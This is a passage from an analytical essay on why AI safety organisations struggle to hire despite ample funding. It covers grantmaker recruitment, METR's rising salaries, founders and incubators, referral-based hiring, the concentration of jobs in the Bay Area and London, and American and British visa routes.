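Muehlhauser stresses in his notice how quickly AI is advancing, which implies that delay does damage and supports a lower bar for hiring grantmakers. The forecast of much more money to come also supports a lower bar, because an unspent $30 million may stay unspent for more than a year. The main argument against lowering the bar is that a poor grantmaker may fund something harmful.

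Offering part-time work would give funders more people to choose from. A funder with experience of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, said that few qualified people want to make grants full-time, though many would do it for about ten hours a week. But assessing someone for a quarter-time job takes as long as for a full-time one, and part-timers tend to leave sooner. A reader of the notice suggested a cheaper test, in which newcomers would start with very small grants and funders would give larger budgets to those who made the best ones. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* estimates that the field will need dozens of new grantmakers.

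### Why higher pay does not fill the posts

In most markets, an employer that can't find staff can offer more money. METR, the non-profit that tests AI systems, has raised its offers substantially. In 2024 it advertised for research scientists at $158,000 to $365,000 a year. By March 2026 it was offering $250,000 to $450,000 for a research post, and much more for exceptional people. It later advertised for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* at $286,000 to $503,000.

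The higher pay did not end the shortage. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite having raised plenty of money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR had about 35 staff. A Chinese account of the same interview, 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger.

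Business Standard reports that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million. If each employee cost $600,000 a year with overheads, that would pay all 35 for more than three years. In this case, funders have committed the money, but the employer has not yet spent it. METR's salaries have also kept rising. *METR DFIR Role* (Ottenheimer, 2026), a critical commentary on one of its job advertisements, quotes $402,048 to $578,583 for a specialist in investigating cyberattacks.

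METR's experience is good evidence against the idea that employers are short of technical staff simply because they pay too little. It would be stronger evidence if METR had published how many people applied, how many it judged competent and how many declined its offers. Higher pay may have attracted people METR would otherwise have lost. METR's experience also does not rule out that an organisation paying much less could attract a head of operations by raising the salary.

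One problem is that there are few experienced people to hire. Suppose ten organisations each need a research lead and only eight suitable people exist. If one organisation doubles its offer, it will probably fill its post, but two of the ten posts will still be empty. Hiring someone away from another organisation may be useful if the new job matters more than the old one. The field gains an extra person only if higher pay attracts someone from outside, persuades someone to stay, or encourages more people to train for the work, which takes years.

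Someone who hires for METR said it tried not to take people from other good work, and that only two or three of its employees at the time had previously worked full-time on technical AI safety. Another participant disagreed, saying they recognised about half the staff as people who had been around the field for four to eight years. Both could be right if many of those people had been students, volunteers or job-seekers. Hiring such people could also turn part of the surplus of applicants into staff.

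Raising pay to fill vacancies can also be expensive. Suppose a team of 20 people earning $200,000 each raises everyone's salary to $250,000 and attracts two more people. The newcomers cost $500,000 a year and the raises for existing staff cost another $1 million, so each extra person costs $750,000 a year. The team could pay only the newcomers more, but colleagues doing the same job may resent it.

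Donors may also object to high salaries. One donor said he was slightly nervous about charities that pay full market wages, because staff who could earn more elsewhere have less reason to exaggerate what their charity achieves. The funder with experience of the Long-Term Future Fund found that suspicion of self-dealing made it difficult to pay very competitive salaries throughout the non-profit world. METR has evidently overcome this, but a new organisation with one cautious donor might not.

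Companies can respond with higher offers. OpenAI advertised a safety research post at $295,000 to $445,000 in May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent*. METR's salaries compare well with that, and METR calls them competitive with those at the leading AI companies. But company staff may also receive shares, and KSL expects many Anthropic employees to become millionaires when they sell theirs. Once they can sell, some may be able to afford to move to a non-profit, though nobody knows how many will want to.

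### Founders

If existing organisations can't absorb the money, funders can pay for new ones. A successful founder creates several jobs, possibly including some for people other employers reject, and brings another manager into the field. Coefficient Giving wants dozens of new projects, among them a credible scorecard for AI companies and more outside auditors. In September 2026 it was advertising *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives.

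Several incubators help people start AI safety organisations, including Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and the Constellation Incubator. Other programmes offer some of the same practical help. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, for example, gives grants, office space and computing to projects in San Francisco and Berlin, and prioritises people who will work there in person. Such support covers some early costs, but a new organisation still needs someone to manage its staff and run its operations.

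Funders and incubators face the same difficulty with founders as employers do with applicants, except that a founder has no manager to correct early mistakes. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that founders usually need credibility to get backing from an incubator or funder, and usually gain it through a research career. The selective research programmes therefore exclude many people who might be good at building organisations. The 2019 start-up whose funder relied on references faced a similar obstacle.

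Funders can learn more about an applicant by paying for, say, six months' work and making the rest of the grant depend on the results, as an employer does with a trial. They can also decide faster. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for projects on what countries other than America and China can do about AI, offers about $10 million in total. The first form should take someone with a project in mind less than an hour, and Astralis expects to decide within eight weeks. But a quick first form will probably attract more applications, which someone still has to judge.

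A new organisation doesn't always increase the number of jobs. Suppose a research lead who supervises four people leaves to found an organisation that will employ ten if it succeeds. If nobody can replace the lead, the field loses four supervised places. The expected number of jobs then rises only if the new organisation has a better than 40% chance of success. A founder from outside the field avoids this loss. Muehlhauser says that much of his team's success in creating projects has come from finding people outside its immediate networks who then built large organisations.

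He also calls the shortage of available founders a bottleneck, but says grantmakers can ease it by spending more time searching. Someone who had done incubator work was less optimistic. They had found it usually more effective to found one organisation than to get other people to found two, because it is hard to pass on a vision or to find talented people who aren't already doing something as good.

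*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that founders are scarce, and no incubator that had reported a shortage of promising ones. It offers a rough guess that people start a few tens of AI safety organisations a year, and that perhaps only a few achieve much. There may be enough founders but too little support for them. Incubators could help settle this by publishing how many more applicants they would have backed if they had more money or mentors, and how many places they left empty.

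## Hiring through networks, in a few cities, under visa limits

Muehlhauser's team found some of its most successful founders outside its usual circle, but employers filling ordinary jobs tend to look within their own networks. MATS Research found that these employers have little time to supervise a struggling hire, so they trust the opinion of a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust an interview.

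AI companies also have jobs for people who turn safety research into working products. They fill many of these with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes personal connections as the most promising way for generalists to get a first job, since the research fellowships rarely admit them.

A good candidate whom nobody in the field knows is therefore at a disadvantage, and living in the wrong country makes it worse.

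### What economists have found about referrals

In 1991 the economist James Montgomery published a model of why employers prefer referrals. The model assumes that workers are either good or bad at the job, that employers can't tell which before hiring them, and that people tend to know others of similar ability. So an employer with a good worker is better off hiring someone that worker knows than a stranger. But referrals take good people out of the open market, which lowers the average quality of those left. Employers then offer lower wages to strangers, including good workers who know nobody.

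Suppose half of 100 candidates are good, and employers hire 25 of them through referrals, 20 good and five poor. Of the 75 who remain, only 30 are good, or 40%. An employer that advertises to them may conclude that candidates without referrals are weak, although referrals lowered the average by removing mostly good candidates. In Montgomery's model, candidates without referrals get lower wages. AI safety employers usually set the salary in advance, so these candidates are more likely to be rejected instead.

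*The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (Burks, Cowgill, Hoffman and Housman, 2015), the best-known study of how referred workers perform, covers nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology. Referred applicants had similar skills on paper to other applicants but were more likely to get an offer and to accept it. Once hired, they were much less likely to quit. They were about as productive as other workers on most measures, though referred truckers had fewer accidents and referred staff at the technology firms produced more patents. In trucking and call centres, where the researchers could estimate profit per worker, referred workers earned their employers more, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

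This modestly supports what AI safety employers do. A small team loses a lot when someone quits, so lower turnover would help, and the patents are the closest thing to research in the study. But the firms were large, and most of their work was nothing like AI safety. A mentor who has supervised a candidate for three months may also know much more about their work than an ordinary employee knows about a friend's.

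The earlier figures for the best of a hundred candidates suggest when a short list of referrals is good enough. If an employer assesses 100 strangers with a validity of 0.4, its choice should perform about 1.0 standard deviation above average. If it considers only ten people, but information from their former colleagues raises the validity to 0.6, its choice should be about 0.9 above average, which is nearly as good and takes 90 fewer applications to find. If the colleagues mostly recommend people they like, and the validity stays at 0.4, its choice should be only about 0.6 above average.

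### Where Open Philanthropy's best applicants came from

Open Philanthropy tried to reach people for its 2018 research analyst round through a podcast, social media, emails to university departments and personal approaches. Muehlhauser reports how the people who did best had heard about the job.

| Group | People | Came through several sources in existing networks | Might not have applied without encouragement |
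|---|---|---|---|
| Best performers on the work tests | 58 | 90% | 26% |
| Invited to the trial | 17 | At least 10 | 7 |
| Hired | 5 | At least 2 | 3 |

None of the 58 came from "cold" outreach, meaning approaches to people with no connection to the organisation.

These figures leave out how all the other applicants heard about the job, so they don't establish that the best candidates are already in the network. If 90% of those other applicants also came through the network, network applicants did no better than anyone else. If only 60% did, people from the network were six times as likely as other applicants to be among the 58.

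| Share of all applicants who came through the network | How much likelier they were than others to be among the 58 |
|---|---|
| 90% | No likelier |
| 75% | 3 times |
| 60% | 6 times |
| 50% | 9 times |

Muehlhauser doesn't say how many people received a cold approach, either. It would be unsurprising for none of them to reach the top 58 in a large round if 20 applied, but a striking failure if 500 did.

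People in the network might also have scored better without being better analysts. One of the tests may have favoured people who already knew certain ideas, which they could have picked up from the same podcast that told them about the job. Blind marking doesn't correct for this. It also didn't produce the varied group of candidates Open Philanthropy wanted. Open Philanthropy made special efforts to reach people from under-represented backgrounds, but Muehlhauser calls the lack of diversity among applicants a sourcing failure.

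The last column of the first table may be the most useful to an employer, because it suggests that some excellent candidates don't apply unless someone asks them to. Muehlhauser counted anyone he thought had at least a 25% chance of not applying without encouragement. That was 26% of the 58, or about 15 people, so encouragement may have brought in as few as four. Even four would be worth a few emails. But staff can only encourage people they have heard of, so the practice widens the gap between people inside the network and people outside it.

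Open Philanthropy acknowledged that being known helped applicants. On the EA Forum that year, someone asked Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the organization, how to become a better candidate for the jobs. He suggested doing objectively impressive things, publishing work that shows how one thinks, or getting to know people in the movement to improve the odds of a meaningful referral.

### Open rounds or short lists

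Siobhan Ball, the applicant who questioned the talent shortage in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, wanted employers to rely more on professional networks, though not on friendships. For a mid-level communications job, she would pick 10 to 15 active job-seekers from a directory of professionals, interview a handful and hire one, advertising only if that failed. She argued that in a small movement a good reputation is a kind of merit. She knew someone who had spent eight years at a leading organisation and was now competing with newcomers for her next job, which seemed a waste of what employers already knew about her.

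Another participant also preferred recommendations, on the grounds that an open round may look fairer but often rewards skill at writing a résumé.

A hiring manager replied that networks form partly on merit and partly because people prefer others like themselves. In an open round, people can apply without first working out how to meet the right person. He thought directories were a useful supplement, but employers would need to screen even a list of the best candidates for every kind of job. Experience in one job doesn't make someone a good fit for another, so he would compare the woman with eight years' service with everyone else.

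Which side is right depends on the job. Ball's approach suits work that many people can do well, where the tenth candidate in a directory may be almost as good as the best in the country. It would also have helped her own search, since she was already in the directories. For a job that hardly anyone can fill, such as head of operations, the employer needs to consider every plausible candidate, including many people it probably doesn't know. Many of the promising operations people the matchmaker found were probably too new to AI safety to know many employers.

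An employer can also do both by inviting people it knows, advertising to everyone else, and grading them all on the same test without seeing their names. A referral would then get someone invited to the test but wouldn't affect their score. This takes more work than using a short list and loses some of the information in a good reference, so a sensible employer would consider references at the last stage.

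Hiring only through networks would also make it even harder for employers to notice the good people they miss. Open Philanthropy advertised widely, so it could at least compare strangers with people it knew.

### Where the jobs are

Networks form most easily among people who live near each other, and AI safety employers cluster in a few places. In November 2026, the list of recommended employers on the 80,000 Hours job board had 47 entries for AI safety and policy, a few of which were collections such as American policy fellowships. Many entries appeared under more than one region.

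| Region | Entries | Marked as offering visa sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| US West Coast | 23 | 9 |
| US East Coast | 16 | 1 |
| United Kingdom | 11 | 4 |
| Rest of Europe | 7 | 0 |
| Remote | 17 | 4 |

Of the 47, 30 have some presence in the United States and none is listed under Asia. The regions are rough, and at least one entry is misplaced, since a fellowship in Cambridge is listed under the rest of Europe. Employers without a sponsorship label may sometimes sponsor visas too.

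Counting employers understates how much of the hiring is at the big companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had 95 of the roughly 270 openings counted in the list, which gives no number for 17 of its entries. Anthropic and OpenAI are listed on the West Coast and Google DeepMind in Britain.

In an older, undated count from the discussion *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, 61 of the 112 AI safety and policy jobs on the same board (54%) were in San Francisco and 16 (14%) were in London. For AI engineering jobs in general, AI Dev Board's *AI Engineering* (2026) reported 48% in the San Francisco Bay Area and 5.6% in London, out of nearly 5,000 jobs whose location it could identify. So safety jobs seem to have been about as concentrated in the Bay Area as AI engineering jobs in general, with a larger share in London.

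A comment on *An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area* gives two reasons why the Bay Area is a hub. GiveWell and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute both moved there from elsewhere to be near their funders, and the leading AI companies and two major universities are there anyway. Policy jobs are more often in Washington or Brussels.

### Remote work

Remote work would be the obvious remedy, but only four of the 47 entries are listed only under remote work: Apart Research, Epoch AI, the Institute for Law & AI and the Safe AI Forum. In all, 17 entries allow it for at least some jobs. Fast AI Jobs' *Only 13% of AI Startup Jobs Are Remote* (2026), a vendor's count, puts the remote share at 13% of more than 28,000 openings at AI start-ups. AI safety may be somewhat more flexible, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first counts employers that allow remote work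 for any of their jobs and the second counts individual jobs.

Employers often treat remote work as an exception. In the discussion that Karnofsky hosted in 2018, Muehlhauser said Open Philanthropy might hire an analyst who worked mostly from elsewhere, but would hold that person to a higher bar. He said someone who had already excelled in the office would more easily get permission to work remotely. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly preferred its summer fellows to come to London but considered people who couldn't, and one year it had one fully remote fellow.

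A higher bar for remote staff makes sense if supervision is scarce. A newcomer in the office can ask a quick question, and a manager can see when they are stuck. Someone eight time zones away may lose a day waiting for an answer. The argument is much weaker for the experienced people employers say they can't find, because they need little supervision.

### What it costs to move

In job advertisements from summer 2026, 80,000 Hours said that pay depended on experience and location.

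| Where the person works | Salary |
|---|---|
| San Francisco | $151,000 to $176,000 |
| Washington | $133,000 to $155,000 |
| Elsewhere in the United States, remotely | $116,000 to $135,000 |
| London | £93,000 to £109,000 |
| Outside the United States, remotely | £81,000 to £94,000 |

The same person would earn about 30% more in San Francisco than working remotely from elsewhere in the country, and about 15% more in Washington. The higher pay helps employees who move after getting the job, but not applicants who move first to find one.

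Suppose someone spends six months looking for work in Berkeley, where living costs them $2,000 a month more than at home. If being there raises their chance of a job from 10% to 20%, they have paid $12,000 for ten percentage points, or $120,000 for each extra job. For most people that isn't worth it unless they value the job far more than the alternative. Someone with a family or a mortgage would pay more, and someone who needs a visa may not be allowed to stay that long.

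*most EAs should probably not be living in high cost-of-living (HCOL) areas* argued in July 2026 that people who can do their work anywhere should think hard before moving. People had repeatedly pressed its writer to move to the Bay Area, mostly to work on AI safety. Cheap housing lets people save money, which allows them to take risks such as starting an organisation.

One commenter on the post replied that a person can't save more by cutting expenses than they already spend, but might earn or achieve ten times as much in the right city. The commenter recommended Berkeley or London for safety and Washington for governance. This assumes that moving causes the gain. It may for someone who has an offer or a skill that employers would notice at once, but that is less likely for the typical applicant. If every applicant moved, they would all pay rent in those cities, and the number of jobs would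 stay the same.

### Who needs a visa

About 40% of applicants in Open Philanthropy's 2018 round said they would need a visa to work in the United States, according to Muehlhauser. So did 30% of the 58 best performers, or about 17 people. Karnofsky had told applicants he didn't expect needing a visa to matter much in deciding who advanced. But Open Philanthropy found it fairly difficult to get visas for promising people that year, though Muehlhauser says it has since made substantial progress.

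An employer with hundreds of good applicants loses little by rejecting those who need a visa. Visa limits matter more for senior posts. The earlier example had a job with three independent requirements and 500 applicants, of whom four on average were suitable. If 40% of the applicants can't work in the country, that average falls to 2.4, and the chance of finding nobody suitable rises from 2% to 9%.

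### American visas

The H-1B is the main American visa for graduates in professional jobs. The government can issue 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees (Faegre Drinker, *Department of Homeland Security Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Cap-Subject Petitions*). When employers asked for more, a lottery used to give everyone the same chance. A Department of Homeland Security rule (DHS, 2025) now favours higher-paid workers by giving each person between one and four entries, depending on their wage level (Barnes & Thornburg, *Weighted Odds*).

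Before the first wage-weighted H-1B lottery, the law firm Akin Gump estimated the chance of selection at 61%, 46% and 31% for the top three wage levels, according to *DHS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Selection for FY 2027* on the news aggregator Particle.news. By the same proportions, the lowest level would have a chance of about 15%.

| Wage level | Entries | Estimated chance in one year | Chance in three yearly attempts |
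|---|---|---|---|
| I (lowest) | 1 | 15% | 39% |
| II | 2 | 31% | 67% |
| III | 3 | 46% | 84% |
| IV (highest) | 4 | 61% | 94% |

The actual chances in 2026 were probably better, because registrations fell by nearly 40%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle* (2026). But the wage levels still rank in the same order, which is bad for juniors at non-profits. The levels compare a salary with the usual pay for that occupation in that area. A San Francisco non-profit's salaries are compared with those at technology companies, so a salary that would look generous elsewhere may earn only one or two entries in the lottery.

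The timing of the H-1B lottery also makes hiring harder. EB-5 Insights' *USCIS Finalizes Wage-Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule Effective Feb. 27, 2026* (2026) gives the employer registration period as 4 to 19 March 2026, for visas that begin with the fiscal year in October. Someone who got a job offer in April 2026 would have to wait for the March 2027 lottery and could not start until that October, 18 months after the offer. Few small organisations will keep a post open for that long, especially for a candidate who may not be selected.

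The $100,000 fee that President Trump proclaimed in September 2025 for new H-1B petitions, chiefly those for workers outside the country, has added to the uncertainty. Spread over three years, it would add 22% to the cost of employing someone on a $150,000 salary. One court upheld the fee. In June 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down the steps the government had taken to collect it, and an appeals court refused to restore them while the case continued. In September Trump extended the fee for another year, and a second judge, in California, blocked it.

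The government has appealed in both cases. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump’s $100,000 fee* reports that it has meanwhile begun approving petitions filed without the payment, though some have taken longer than they should. *US Courts Block Trump’s $100,000 H-1B Fee As Visa Approvals Resume* reports that the immigration service says it would resume collecting the money if it won. Employers can therefore petition for someone from abroad without paying the fee for now, but they can't be sure what the next hire will cost.

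People already in the United States who change to an H-1B from another status, such as a student visa, are exempt from the $100,000 fee, according to Mondaq's *Presidential Proclamation Extends $100K H-1B Fee*. This gives foreign students at American universities an advantage over equally good candidates abroad. The advantage may not last, because in August 2026 the administration proposed a separate $103,265 fee that would also apply to these students.

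American law exempts universities, their affiliated non-profits, and non-profit and government research organisations from the yearly visa limit. These employers can skip the lottery and apply at any time of year, whatever the wage level. Under a definition that took effect in January 2025, a non-profit counts as a research organisation if research is one of its fundamental activities. Some AI safety groups should meet that test, but one that mainly lobbies or runs courses might not. In 2025 the administration listed a revision of these exemptions among its planned rules, so they may not last. Mondaq's list of exemptions from the $100,000 fee doesn't include non-profits, so an exempt research group hiring from abroad might still have to pay it.

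**The O-1** is for people of extraordinary ability. It has no yearly limit, no lottery and no $100,000 fee. A researcher usually has to supply at least three of eight kinds of evidence, which include published articles, original contributions of major significance, reviewing other people's work, and high pay. Senior scientists with well-known papers can often do this, but recent graduates with one workshop paper usually can't yet, though a couple of productive years may be enough.

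### British visas

Neither of the two main British routes has a lottery. A Skilled Worker visa requires a job offer from an employer licensed by the government to sponsor people. The job normally has to be at graduate level. From July 2025, it also had to pay at least £41,700 a year or the usual rate for the occupation, whichever was higher, though the minimum was £33,400 for some people early in their careers. Many research jobs in London pay enough. The licence may be harder for an organisation of five people that has never sponsored anyone, because it brings paperwork and reporting duties.

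Applicants for a Global Talent visa don't need an employer. They need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, or one of certain fellowships, grants or prizes. They can apply as established or potential leaders, so the route is open to some junior researchers. The visa also lets them change jobs freely, which suits people who move between short contracts.

| Route | Lottery | How well it suits a junior researcher at a small non-profit |
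|---|---|---|
| H-1B within the yearly limit | Yes | Poorly, because low wage levels get few entries and the wait can exceed a year |
| H-1B at an exempt employer | No | Best of the American routes, if the employer qualifies |
| O-1 | No | Only with an unusually strong record |
| Skilled Worker | No | Well, if the employer has a licence and pays enough |
| Global Talent | No | Well for someone with good publications and referees |

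For a junior applicant without the right to work in either country, London will often be the more realistic choice, even though it has fewer jobs.

### Government posts

A visa isn't enough for many government jobs. American federal agencies generally hire only citizens for the civil service and almost always restrict security clearance to citizens. The European Commission, which runs the EU's AI Office, normally requires its staff to be citizens of a member state. The British civil service is open to British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other Europeans, but reserves certain posts for British citizens. Clearance can also require several years' residence in Britain, commonly five for work with secret material.

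These rules help explain why employers surveyed by 80,000 Hours in 2025 found it hard to recruit European citizens with AI context. Employers in Brussels can't relax the citizenship requirement to hire an excellent applicant from California or Bangalore. Training won't help, because citizenship takes years to acquire. Such a post can therefore stay empty even after hundreds of people apply and the employer assesses them all correctly.

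### What programmes do about it

Fellowships can avoid some of the visa problem by running in two countries. For summer 2026, most MATS fellows were to work in Berkeley, with London as a fallback for those who couldn't get an American visa, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, a listing on an EA opportunities board. Some mentors were already in Britain, and the extension after the first 12 weeks was to be in London. Fellows in London still get a mentor who can vouch for them, although they may meet fewer of the people who hire in Berkeley.

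Employers can also work around some visa limits. The Centre for the Governance of AI has jobs in Britain and on the American East Coast, and Apollo Research has them in London and on the West Coast, so either could place a hire in whichever country will admit them. An organisation with one office can engage someone abroad as a contractor, or through a local company that employs them on its behalf. Working from abroad suits a writer or a software engineer, but is harder for someone who has to handle an unreleased model on a secure site or meet congressional staff in person.
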